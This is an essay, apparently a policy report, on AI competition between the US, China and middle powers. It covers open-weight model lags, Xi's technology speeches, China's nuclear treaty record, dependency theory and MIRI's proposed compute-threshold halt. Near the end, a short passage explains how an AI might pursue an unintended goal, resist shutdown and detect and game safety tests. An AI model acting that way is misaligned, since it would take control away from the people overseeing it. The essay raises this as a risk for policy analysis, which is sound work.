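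Any such figure covers only models that outsiders can test. It also depends on companies continuing to release their best models openly, and Epoch AI describes how often they change their minds. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed ones, and Meta backed away from open weights before saying it would eventually return to them. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

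### Whether nearly the best is good enough for business

For much office work, a few months' lag probably matters little. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, and that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese ones. At the time, Chinese open-weight models were the top five by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models.

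Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that open and closed models will both do for tasks shorter than about eight hours, where it puts the dividing line between them.

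The evidence from the market is less one-sided than the OpenRouter ranking suggests. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. According to a RAND study that CFR cites, American models received 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, although this was before the strongest Chinese releases. Anthropic's revenue is also a sign that many customers will pay extra for a better model when cheaper ones are available.

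Gertz and Kilcrease think it is very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" AI will take. A government considering junior status would also need to know whether firms that use the second-best model lose business to rivals that use the best, and download counts and benchmark scores don't measure that.

### Where the second-best model may lose

The main objection to the case for access and imitation concerns direct contests between AI systems, such as a bank's defences against its attackers. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that middle powers need access to the best foreign defences to be safe from AI-powered threats.

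Open-weight models seem to trail by more in cyber operations than in general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

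A later joint test by AISI and CAISI gave some reason for doubt. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

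AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone gets similar abilities without safeguards. A country limited to open-weight models would not have this head start, because its defenders would get each new ability on the same day as criminals.

However, a better model would not always help the defender. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker did not need the best model, and a user's safety depended mainly on how quickly the browser's maker could deliver the fix.

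These tests also measure attack much better than defence. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and little of the protective software a real bank would run. The results show that newer models are better at breaking in, but they don't show how often a defender with an older model would lose.

The evidence is thinner still for war. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, except some military tasks in which a few milliseconds could matter. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models close behind the leaders may be adequate for core military functions, including intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems. Neither article tests its claim against a battle between forces with unequal AI.

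The worry about direct contests applies even when the gap in ability is small. If two trading firms have almost equally good models and both want the same mispriced share, the faster one buys it and the other gets nothing.

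## China's refusal of second place and the memory of missed industrial revolutions

For three decades China grew rich much as the case for imitation predicts, by buying or copying machines and methods developed in richer countries and combining them with cheap labour and a very large market. On 4 March 2013, ten days before he became president, Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that this would not work much longer. *习近平关于科技创新论述摘编*, an official compilation of his remarks on innovation, includes what he said. China had been living off the results of the last industrial revolution, he told them, first with second-hand foreign technology and later with current technology. He warned that if it carried on, the gap would widen and China would stay locked into the low end of industry.

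Xi gave two reasons in his speeches that year. Imported technology soon goes out of date, so a country that relies on it falls behind and has to import again. Suppliers also become less willing to sell as the buyer grows stronger, and the most important technology is not for sale. For example, in April 2018 the US government barred American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, which halted its main operations within weeks. On 28 May, with the ban still in force, Xi warned China's scientists that core technologies might not be available when the country needed them. The party published the speech three years later, and DigiChina, a Stanford project, translated it as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021). ZTE got its suppliers back in July 2018, but the American chip controls of October 2022 applied to the whole country.

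### The revolutions China missed

These warnings draw on a story that Chinese children learn at school. Britain's victory in the First Opium War of 1839–42 began what Chinese textbooks call the century of humiliation. Foreign powers forced open China's ports, took Hong Kong and Taiwan, and occupied Beijing in 1860 and 1900. Japan's invasion of 1937 killed millions. The Communist Party dates the end of the humiliation to its victory in 1949, so keeping China strong is part of its claim to rule.

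Xi told the story at length on 9 June 2014, in a speech to the national academies of science and engineering, *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话* (2014). He began by noting that 2014 was a *jiawu* year, which comes every sixty years in the traditional calendar. In 1894, also a *jiawu* year, China had gone to war with Japan and lost. Xi said that from the Ming dynasty onwards, China's rulers had shut the country off from the world's science and missed one chance after another to make it rich and strong. After the Opium War, countries with much smaller economies, populations and territories defeated it repeatedly. He concluded that size does not make a country strong, and that backward technology was one of the root causes of China's defeats. In this account China lost wealth, military security and independence together, which is what Winter-Levy and Leicht fear for countries that fall behind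 in AI.

Chinese schools sum up the lesson in a saying, *luohou jiu yao aida*, or "the backward will be beaten", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation*. The saying echoes a 1931 speech in which Stalin told Soviet factory managers that those who fall behind get beaten. China's national innovation strategy, which CSET has translated, states that a major cause of the country's modern stagnation was that China "let previous technological revolutions pass it by".

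This account is only partly right as history. In 1894 China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships that were heavier than anything in the Japanese navy. But the fleet was short of shells, training and money, and it lost, so advanced equipment was evidently not enough.

A story in Xi's 2014 speech fits this better. In the late seventeenth century, the Kangxi emperor had Jesuit missionaries teach him astronomy, mathematics, anatomy and music, once for two years and five months without a break. In 1708 his government had the missionaries start mapping China, and ten years later it had one of the best maps in the world. The court kept the map secret, but the missionaries took their data home and published it, and for a long time Europeans knew China's geography better than the Chinese did. Xi's moral was that unused knowledge does nothing for a country. This is close to Ding's argument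 about diffusion, and it doesn't require China to invent anything first.

### Bends, lanes and new racetracks

Xi told the academies that China could come from behind by "overtaking on the bend" (*wandao chaoche*), and he used a similar phrase about internet technology in his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016). The image comes from motor racing, where the faster car stays in front on a straight road, but a skilful driver can get past on a bend because everyone has to slow down and steer.

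A related phrase, "overtaking by changing lanes" (*huandao chaoche*), means moving to a different technology, where the leader's long experience counts for less. Electric cars are the usual example. Chinese companies never caught up with Toyota or Volkswagen in petrol engines, but they now make most of the world's electric cars. Li Donghong of Tsinghua University, quoted by Chinascope, makes the general argument that new technological revolutions often change the course of industrial progress, which gives countries like China an opening.

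Xi also applied the racing metaphor to rules. In 2014 he said that other countries had already written the rules for the existing track and China could only follow them, but that it could help build a new track from the start and help write its rules. A country that thinks this way will care who drafts an AI agreement as well as what the agreement allows.

None of this commits China to leading in every field. On 21 August 2013, according to the official compilation, Xi told science ministry officials that China could not catch up in some core technologies even by 2050, and that it should look for "asymmetric" ways to compete in those. A year later he said that China should not simply do whatever the developed countries were doing. He can evidently accept second place in some technologies for decades, so it matters whether he counts AI among them.

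### What Xi has said about AI

Every few weeks the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, holds a study session, and two of these sessions have dealt with AI. At each session, an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech, which the state news agency Xinhua then summarises. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, these summaries are worth reading closely because Xi says so little about AI in public.

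On 31 October 2018, Xi called AI a "lead goose", the bird that the rest of the formation follows. He said that developing it faster would affect whether China could seize the new round of technological revolution, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He wanted China to be in the front rank of AI theory and to control the critical technologies. He does not describe any other field in quite this way in his speeches. If AI drives progress in other technologies, China cannot concede AI and make up the loss elsewhere.

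The second session took place on 25 April 2025, two and a half years after American chip controls took effect. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi explains what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI". The Chinese word, *youshi*, can also mean "advantage", a less exclusive aim. He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, Chinese control of high-end chips and basic software, and a strong focus on applications. He listed four Chinese strengths, all of which concern putting AI to use: its data, its unmatched industrial system, its many possible uses for AI and its room for market growth.

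The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the legislature passed in March 2026, has a similar emphasis. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reads it as a shift from judging success mainly by self-sufficiency in chips toward deploying AI throughout the economy. The plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits and has a separate chapter on computing power. It still promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other core technologies. Janes reports that it also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

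China's stated ambitions have grown since 2014. Information scientist Meicen Sun says in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years ago Chinese policymakers mainly wanted not to be too far behind the United States. In a 2026 speech to scientists, Xi described China as turning from a participant in world science into a pioneer and leader. He told them to "seize the historic opportunity" and make China a science and technology power by 2035, according to a translation in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*.

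Neither Xinhua's accounts of the two Politburo sessions nor the translated text of the 2026 speech mentions the Opium War. The 2014 speech covers both humiliation and AI, but it mentions AI as one of several technologies that were making better robots possible. The phrase "new round of technological revolution" links the later statements to the older story. The Center for Strategic Translation explains that Chinese leaders use it to mean a change on the scale of steam power or electricity, which could overturn the existing order as steam did in the nineteenth century. Chinese officials would readily connect such a change with China's humiliation in that century.

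### The bomb and the treaty

China has already had to decide whether to accept junior status in a decisive technology. Mao Zedong approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan. Two months later President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet. In 1956 Mao told colleagues that a country needed the bomb to avoid being bullied.

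The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to give China a sample nuclear weapon, then withdrew the offer in June 1959. Chinese scientists named their own project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. They kept working through a famine that killed tens of millions. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, is said to have declared that China would build the bomb even if its people had to pawn their trousers. China tested one on 16 October 1964, promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and called for a world summit to abolish them.

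Meanwhile, China refused the agreements that the other nuclear powers were making. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned above-ground nuclear tests in 1963, Beijing called the treaty a fraud that would preserve their monopoly. It also condemned the NPT of 1968 as a discriminatory bargain that let two superpowers keep their arsenals while disarming everyone else.

Yet China could have joined the NPT from the first day as one of its privileged nuclear-weapon states, because it had tested a bomb 26 months before the treaty's cut-off date. It stayed out for another 24 years, partly because the government in Taiwan had signed the treaty in China's name and held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. Beijing also presented itself as a champion of the countries that the treaty treated as inferior.

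China's interests changed after Mao's death. It wanted foreign reactors and joined the IAEA in 1984. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it also wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. France, the other nuclear power outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join, and Beijing announced the same decision that August. China acceded on 9 March 1992 under the same terms it had called discriminatory, which gave it senior rank as a nuclear-weapon state and let it keep all its warheads.

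China has denounced unequal agreements, but in 1996 it signed a nuclear test ban that put it at a disadvantage. By then it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban on all further testing would preserve a large American advantage in experience. Neither country has ratified the treaty. For decades China also kept a few hundred warheads at most while the superpowers had tens of thousands, though it has since been building many more. China could accept the smaller force because its strategists believed in something like minimum deterrence, the view that a small force able to survive an attack and retaliate is enough.

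China therefore never accepted going without nuclear weapons, but it accepted being a much weaker nuclear power. The equivalent in AI would be an agreement under which China kept strong models of its own but stayed somewhat behind the United States. Its nuclear record suggests that it could sign such an agreement if its leaders believed that some level of AI was enough. In 2014, however, Xi compared technological competition to short-track speed skating, in which everyone keeps accelerating and what counts is who can go faster for longer. That comparison implies that no fixed level of technology is enough.

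### Conviction or mobilisation

The Center for Strategic Translation treats Chinese leaders' talk of technological revolution as evidence of what they believe. On its reading, they blame the fall of traditional China on its failure to industrialise, and they see that the two dominant powers of the last three centuries were also the leading innovators. From 2016 the party built its industrial policy around high technology. If this reading is right, no agreement that fixes China in second place could last long, because a Chinese leader who signed one would knowingly be repeating a mistake that the party teaches children to regret.

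Some of the evidence for this reading is hard to dismiss as propaganda. The May 2018 speech was not published until 2021, and DigiChina treats it as a sign of how Xi had been presenting technology strategy to internal audiences. He made the same argument to the Politburo in September 2013, saying that China had lost its wars through backward technology and must win back "the lost two hundred years". China has also raised its spending on research and development, by 10 percent a year over the last plan period. That spending reached 2.8 percent of national output in 2025, which Xi said in 2026 was above the average of the rich countries in the OECD for the first time.

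The same speeches can also be read as an effort to get people to work harder. Most were given to scientists, and long stretches are complaints about wasted grants, empty titles and discoveries that never reach a factory. The warnings about history apply to nearly everything. In *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), a speech of 30 May 2016, Xi told scientists that a country slow to respond to change could "miss an entire era". His examples of what China needed included deeper drilling for minerals, better medical equipment and an atlas of the brain, but he did not list AI by name. Such a broad warning doesn't show how much China would give up to avoid being second in AI.

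Supporters of this second reading can cite Beijing's emphasis on applications in 2018, 2025 and 2026, which suits a country that expects to gain from AI even if others have the best models. On 30 January 2026 Xi led another Politburo study session, on the industries of the future, and stressed China's comparative advantages and steady progress, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). In 2026 he also warned local governments against blindly chasing fashionable technologies. Xi said in 2025 that AI could be "an international public good", and his government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

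The adoption policy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to concentrate on using the models it can train, whatever its leaders would prefer. China is also spending heavily to escape that position, and a government content to follow would have little reason to fund the plan's "extraordinary measures." The offers of cooperation are compatible with either reading, since a country that wants to write the rules for a new field needs others to join it.

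The two readings are also less opposed than they seem, because a slogan meant to rouse engineers can later restrict the leaders who use it. Xi has told the public for years that falling behind led to invasion, so he would find it difficult to defend a treaty that openly ranked China below the United States. He could much more easily defend an arrangement that gave both countries the same formal rights, even if American models remained better. The history is therefore probably better evidence of the form of agreement China could accept than of the gap in ability it could tolerate.

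### What Beijing said about limits in 2026

Chinese leaders have long known the argument that AI itself is dangerous. In 2018 a lecturer told the country's top legislators that some experts considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. At the 2025 Politburo session Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks" and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

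His 2026 speech made similar points with more urgency. He said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent, and called for ethical standards, better assessment of security risks and stronger protection of critical facilities. These are all ways to manage AI while developing it quickly. He did not propose capping AI's capabilities or pausing its development in any of the speech's six points. In the point about safety, he also told officials to increase China's influence over international rules.

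Some American analysts think such language is a trap. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they predict that the United States would obey an agreement while China cheated and caught up. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War as precedents.

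China's record on arms treaties is mixed. When it was behind in nuclear weapons, it openly rejected the treaties instead of signing them and cheating. But in the mid-1990s, after it had joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The worry about cheating is therefore reasonable, and inspection is essential to any agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg have more trouble explaining why a country that is behind would want a halt that both sides kept. Such a halt would preserve the American lead, which Xi has spent more than a decade telling Chinese scientists to close. Beijing would give up its chance to catch up if it stopped training stronger models and let foreign inspectors check, so it would offer to do this only if it feared something more than second place.

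## Dependency theory and the charge of digital colonialism

Xi's warning in 2013 that China could stay locked into the low end of industry resembles an argument that economists in Latin America made more than sixty years earlier. They argued that poor countries supplied food and metals to the industrial countries and would stay poor as long as they kept that role. In their view, these countries were not simply at an earlier stage of the development that Britain and the United States had gone through. Dependency theory grew out of this argument, and its later versions cover software, data and AI.

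If a junior state merely lags in AI, it receives each advance a few months late and may grow about as fast as the leader. A dependency theorist would instead expect that the state could use very good AI, and even grow for decades, without ever gaining the power to set its own terms.

### Coffee for machines

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch wrote *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950) as the founding text for a new United Nations commission in Santiago. Using British trade prices, he found that a quantity of raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactured goods in 1876–80 bought only 64 in 1936–38. This contradicted the argument of orthodox economists, who thought that Latin America did not need factories. They expected industrial goods to get cheaper as industry became more productive, so a Brazilian coffee grower would share in the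 progress by buying cheaper machines. Industry had probably improved faster than farming, so by their argument the same amount of coffee should have bought more machines over time.

Prebisch's explanation was about wages. In a boom, workers in the industrial countries won higher pay, and in the next slump their unions resisted cuts. Plantation workers rarely had unions, so their pay fell in the slump, and crop prices fell with it. Over many cycles, the industrial "centre" kept the gains from its own inventions and took part of the gains made in the "periphery".

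He used invented numbers to show how farmers and industrial producers can both be better off while industrial producers get most of the gain. In his example, productivity rises by 20 percent in farming and 60 percent in industry. If prices follow costs down, farmers can buy 40 percent more finished goods than before. If industrial incomes rise by 80 percent instead, farmers can buy only 12 percent more, while industrial producers can buy 68 percent more.

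*The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2012) reports that Hans Singer, a German-born economist at the UN, published much the same thesis in the same month, May 1950. Critics objected that the price indexes ignored changes in shipping costs and, as Prebisch had admitted, improvements in manufactured goods. Three decades later Singer thought events had vindicated him, since the relative price of poor countries' raw materials had fallen by another 32 percent between 1957 and early 1982. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the dates chosen, and comparing the average for 1957–60 with that for 1978–81 gives 14 percent. The measure also leaves out oil, whose exporters had formed a cartel and pushed the price up.

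Singer's revision of the thesis is more useful for thinking about AI. By 1971 he put less weight on what a country sold and more on who led in technology. Companies with new and sophisticated products earn something close to monopoly profits. A country that switched from exporting coffee to exporting shirts could therefore still find that its exports bought less and less of what the leading countries made.

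### Growth under foreign control

The economist Andre Gunder Frank went much further in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), arguing that poor countries were underdeveloped because of their ties to richer ones. The rich countries had once been undeveloped, but they had never been underdeveloped in this sense. His clearest case was Brazil, where one region after another boomed by exporting to Europe, then sank into poverty when foreign buyers lost interest. São Paulo had built the largest industry in Latin America while depression and war kept foreigners busy elsewhere, but Frank expected it to fall under foreign control and stall. He concluded that poor countries could now develop only by cutting most of their ties to the rich.

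Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and his Chilean colleague Enzo Faletto thought this was too simple. In *Dependency and development in Latin America* (1979), they agreed that rich and poor countries differed in their position in the world economy as well as in their stage of development. But they argued that a country's position could change, and that its own politics partly determined how. Landowners, exporters and officials often benefited from foreign control and defended it. Argentina and Brazil had even begun to make their own machinery, yet foreigners still controlled much of their industry.

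Cardoso's 1972 essay, also titled *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, explains how growth and dependence can go together. Volkswagen and General Motors were in Latin America to sell cars there, so they needed customers with money. Manufacturing rose from 1 percent of American direct investment in Mexico in 1929 to 68 percent by 1968. Mexicans got factories and jobs, but the technology stayed in the rich countries, and local firms paid for it through licences, patents and royalties. Cardoso dismissed Frank's "development of underdevelopment" as a mistake about how foreign companies now made money.

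Rising incomes in a junior state would count against Frank's version of dependency theory but would not refute Cardoso's. Cardoso's version is therefore closer to Leicht's worry about AI, since Leicht also accepts that the weaker countries may get richer.

### From factories to data

Michael Kwet, who wrote his doctorate on technology in South African schools, extended the argument to computing. *Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019) argues that American companies dominate poorer countries by controlling software, hardware and networks. Kwet's later essay of the same name describes how this works in South African classrooms. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments. It trained teachers to use its programs, and pupils who grew up using those programs might still prefer them if they became programmers.

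Free software once offered a way to avoid dependence, because users can inspect and change it when it runs on their own computers. In Kwet's view, the cloud removed that option by moving the program to a computer that Amazon or Microsoft owns. He also describes a feedback loop like the one Winter-Levy and Leicht describe, with users' data in place of computing power.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias point out in their article *Data Colonialism* that somebody has to arrange shopping, driving or friendship so that a company can record it as data, which, unlike oil, aren't already there to be extracted. They compare this to the way colonists treated land and labour as theirs for the taking, and say it happens wherever people or things are connected to digital networks. A Londoner may then be as much a subject of data colonialism as a Kenyan, so the theory doesn't explain why Kenya would lose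 more than Britain by being junior in AI.

"Colonialism" is a strong word for a software contract. Britain sent warships to open China's ports, while Microsoft's South African customers were elected governments that could have bought something else. But a country can become dependent without being conquered. It may pay a foreign supplier more and more, fail to learn the skills it is paying for, or run its public services on systems that another government can shut down.

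### Rents paid abroad

Economists use "rent" for income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. Complaints about such payments are older than dependency theory. In the late nineteenth century Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian merchant who became a member of the British Parliament, argued that Britain was draining India of wealth through the salaries, pensions and profits sent home. Unlike India, a country that buys AI has a choice about paying, but it can still end up in a poor position.

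Suppose a country has an annual GDP of 100. Foreign AI raises that to 110, and the country pays the supplier 4 a year, for a net gain of 6. Some years later the supplier raises the price to 9. The country now keeps only 1 of the extra 10, but it would lose that 1 by cancelling the contract, so it stays. Singer made the same point about raw materials, where trading on bad terms can still be better than not trading.

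How much the supplier can charge depends on the country's alternatives. If an open-weight model would raise output from 100 to 107 and cost 2 to run, the country could have 105 without the foreign supplier. The supplier could then charge no more than 5 for a model that raises output to 110. An AI bargain that restricted open-weight models would remove this limit on the price.

The country could also end up worse off than before it bought any AI. If its firms had dismissed the people who used to do the work, output might drop to 95 without the AI. The supplier could then charge 12 and leave the country with 98, and the government would still have no reason to cancel, because cancelling would leave the country with 95.

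These figures are invented, and so far competition has made many AI services cheaper. The more immediate danger is probably that prices will start low and rise later. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a philanthropic partnership that will pay for health, education and farming services in poor countries. Many of these services are built on one company's model, and though they may be good, nobody knows what will happen to them when the subsidy ends. The proposed remedy is to pay for independent tests that work with any model, so that a health ministry could compare suppliers and switch.

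### Lost learning

West African farmers grew cotton, mills in Manchester wove it, and West Africans bought back the cloth. In *The New Extraction*, Diallo (2026) sees the same exchange in AI. A clinic or school receives a service that it uses up at once, while the supplier uses data from every use to improve its models and keeps the improvements. A contract can forbid the supplier to train on the customer's data, but even then the clinic's staff learn only how to use a model, not how to build one.

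The work that AI companies send to poor countries may not teach much either. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) gives the example of Indian workers who label images for British technology companies. Kwet reports that content moderators in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, up from $1,400. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) warns that the country's computing graduates may become annotators for foreign systems instead of solving local problems. It also describes "epistemic dependency", in which people come to regard local expertise as a copy of something better from abroad.

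India's own history suggests that low-status work can lead to something better. Its software exporters began in the 1970s by supplying programmers to foreign clients, and they now employ millions of people. But they still mostly sell services, while American firms own the best-known products. This resembles the pattern Cardoso described, in which a country develops while remaining dependent.

Local developers can do better than the leaders at handling local languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions reports that Singapore's SEA-LION models outperform leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. It also describes South Korean efforts to build models that present Korea's own account of its history. A government can value such a model even if a foreign one writes better code, but to build one it needs people who know how to train it.

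### Whose infrastructure

Many governments have tried to escape dependence by buying "sovereign AI", usually a data centre on their own soil. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that Stanford researchers found that what Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell under this name often leaves buyers dependent in a different form. The buyer gains more control over where the machines are and whose law applies to them. It does not gain more control over the underlying technology, so a data centre in Nairobi would not have kept Anthropic's two models running in June 2026.

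African critics have made the charge of colonialism for some years. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) cites the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who argues that the motives of technology companies mirror those of the colonial powers, although corporations now take the lead. In December 2026, Moloto warned of "technological subjugation" in the Mail & Guardian article *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, after South African officials had used a hallucinating AI to draft policy. The scandal is evidence of careless officials at least as much as of foreign power, though officials who cannot judge a model's work are also poorly placed to negotiate its price.

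India has always refused to join the NPT because it considers the treaty unequal. One of the best-known attacks on digital colonialism there came from the billionaire Mukesh Ambani, who in January 2019 recalled Gandhi's campaign against British rule and called for a new one against "data colonisation". He said Indians should own India's data. The next year Facebook and Google invested about $10 billion in his company, Jio Platforms. Cardoso had described such partnerships between local and foreign capital in 1972, and had warned the left against letting business lead the nationalist cause. Governments can misuse nationalist appeals too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites a warning by Min Jiang and Luca Belli that "digital sovereignty" may disguise a wish for more control over citizens.

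Few of these critics want every country to build a rival to OpenAI. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) describes China as the only country in the Global South that can compete with American technology, and questions whether the others should try. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, treats sovereignty as a capacity a country builds, partly by using open systems that work together. Diallo (2026), in *The Open-Source Path to Digital Sovereignty*, prefers open-source tools and chip designs because they need little capital and are hard to cut off. Governments that followed this advice might give up frontier AI without much regret, provided they could still use, study and change the models others released. They would have more reason to refuse a bargain that closed those models to them.

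### South Korea and Taiwan

East Asia's growth soon cast doubt on Frank's claim that poor countries could develop only by cutting most of their ties to rich ones. Taiwan's trade grew from 27 percent of national output in 1960 to 74 percent in 1975, according to Schive, and its people became much richer. Barrett and Whyte (1982), in *Dependency Theory and Taiwan*, called the island a "deviant case". South Korea also grew by exporting to rich countries and buying their technology. Wade (1990), in *Governing the Market*, describes capitalist East Asia's rise as close to a jump up the hierarchy of nations.

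Taiwan and South Korea both began as followers in chipmaking and became leaders. In 1976 a Taiwanese government institute licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to train at RCA's plants. The process was no longer the most advanced, but the engineers learned how to run a chip factory. Veterans of the project later helped to build TSMC, founded in 1987 with Philips of the Netherlands as a large shareholder. TSMC now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In South Korea, Samsung bought a memory-chip design from the American firm Micron in 1983 and led the world in memory chips about ten years later.

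Dependency theorists replied that their theory, at least in Cardoso and Faletto's version, had never ruled this out. *Going for the Gold?* recounts how the sociologist Thomas Gold used their model to explain Taiwan's success. A University of Arizona teaching guide summarises a chapter in which Peter Evans traced the gap between East Asia and Latin America to differences in class structure, history and foreign relations. Land reform after 1945 had broken the power of South Korean and Taiwanese landlords, the group that often defended dependence in Latin America. The United States wanted both countries as allies against communism, so it gave them aid and let them sell to American consumers. Hagen Koo likewise argued that the world economy, social classes and the state together determine how a poor country develops.

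The Korean state was responsible for much of the country's development. Luedde-Neurath (1981), in *Export Orientation in South Korea*, complained that dependency writers had overlooked how firmly the state directed foreign resources as well as attracting them. It decided which industries would get foreign loans and technology, and it pressed companies to export. A government that only buys AI subscriptions for its ministries does not direct foreign resources in any comparable way.

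This reply is good history, but it removes much of the theory's predictive power. If dependence can lead to stagnation in Brazil's Northeast and to TSMC in Taiwan, we can infer little about a country's future from its dependence. *Going for the Gold?* similarly criticizes the whole debate because several approaches explain Taiwan equally well. Frank's stronger claim did yield a prediction, but the prediction was wrong. Forecasts of how AI will affect poor countries also vary widely, and we can't determine which is right by calling those countries dependent.

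East Asia's record is still an uncertain guide to AI, because RCA and Micron sold knowledge that the buyer could keep. A Korean company that sends questions to an American model gets answers but not the model itself. Open-weight models are closer to the RCA licence because engineers can examine them and build on them, but they come without the training data or the chance to work in the laboratory that made them.

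South Korea and Taiwan were also allowed to overtake the countries they learned from. Both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, but neither had to promise that its companies would never make better chips than American ones. An AI bargain that made junior status permanent would require countries to make that promise about AI.

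## The case for a shared halt when AI itself is the danger

If asked to promise never to build better AI than America's, South Korea and Taiwan would have good reason to refuse. They might reconsider if American companies had to accept the same limit, and if the AI they all agreed not to build was likely to kill everyone.

An NPT-style AI bargain treats frontier AI as a prize that a few states keep. Nuclear weapons fit that description fairly well. A bomb stays in its silo until somebody orders its use, so its owner gains protection while other countries bear most of the danger. Superintelligence, however, might not stay under its owner's control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds this danger to the two familiar risks of an arms race, losing the race and starting a war. If nobody can control the technology, the first country to build it gains nothing, and a country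 that forgoes it gives up nothing it could have used.

An AI could be dangerous without being malicious. Developers reward a system for behaving as they want, but they mostly can't tell why it does so. It may have learned a goal other than the intended one that earned the same rewards in training. A superintelligent system could then take resources that people need, and it would have reason to resist being switched off, since shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Tests may not reveal the problem, because current frontier systems can often detect them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

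In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that no country should build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

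Nobody knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable, so a halt set at a cautious limit would also rule out many systems that would have been safe and valuable.

### What MIRI's draft would prohibit

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025, with a preamble modelled on the NPT's. Article I bars every member from developing superintelligence or letting anyone else do so on its territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training, counted in basic arithmetic operations.

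New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep improving models trained before the agreement, but with no more than 10²³ further operations. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit for new runs, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025.

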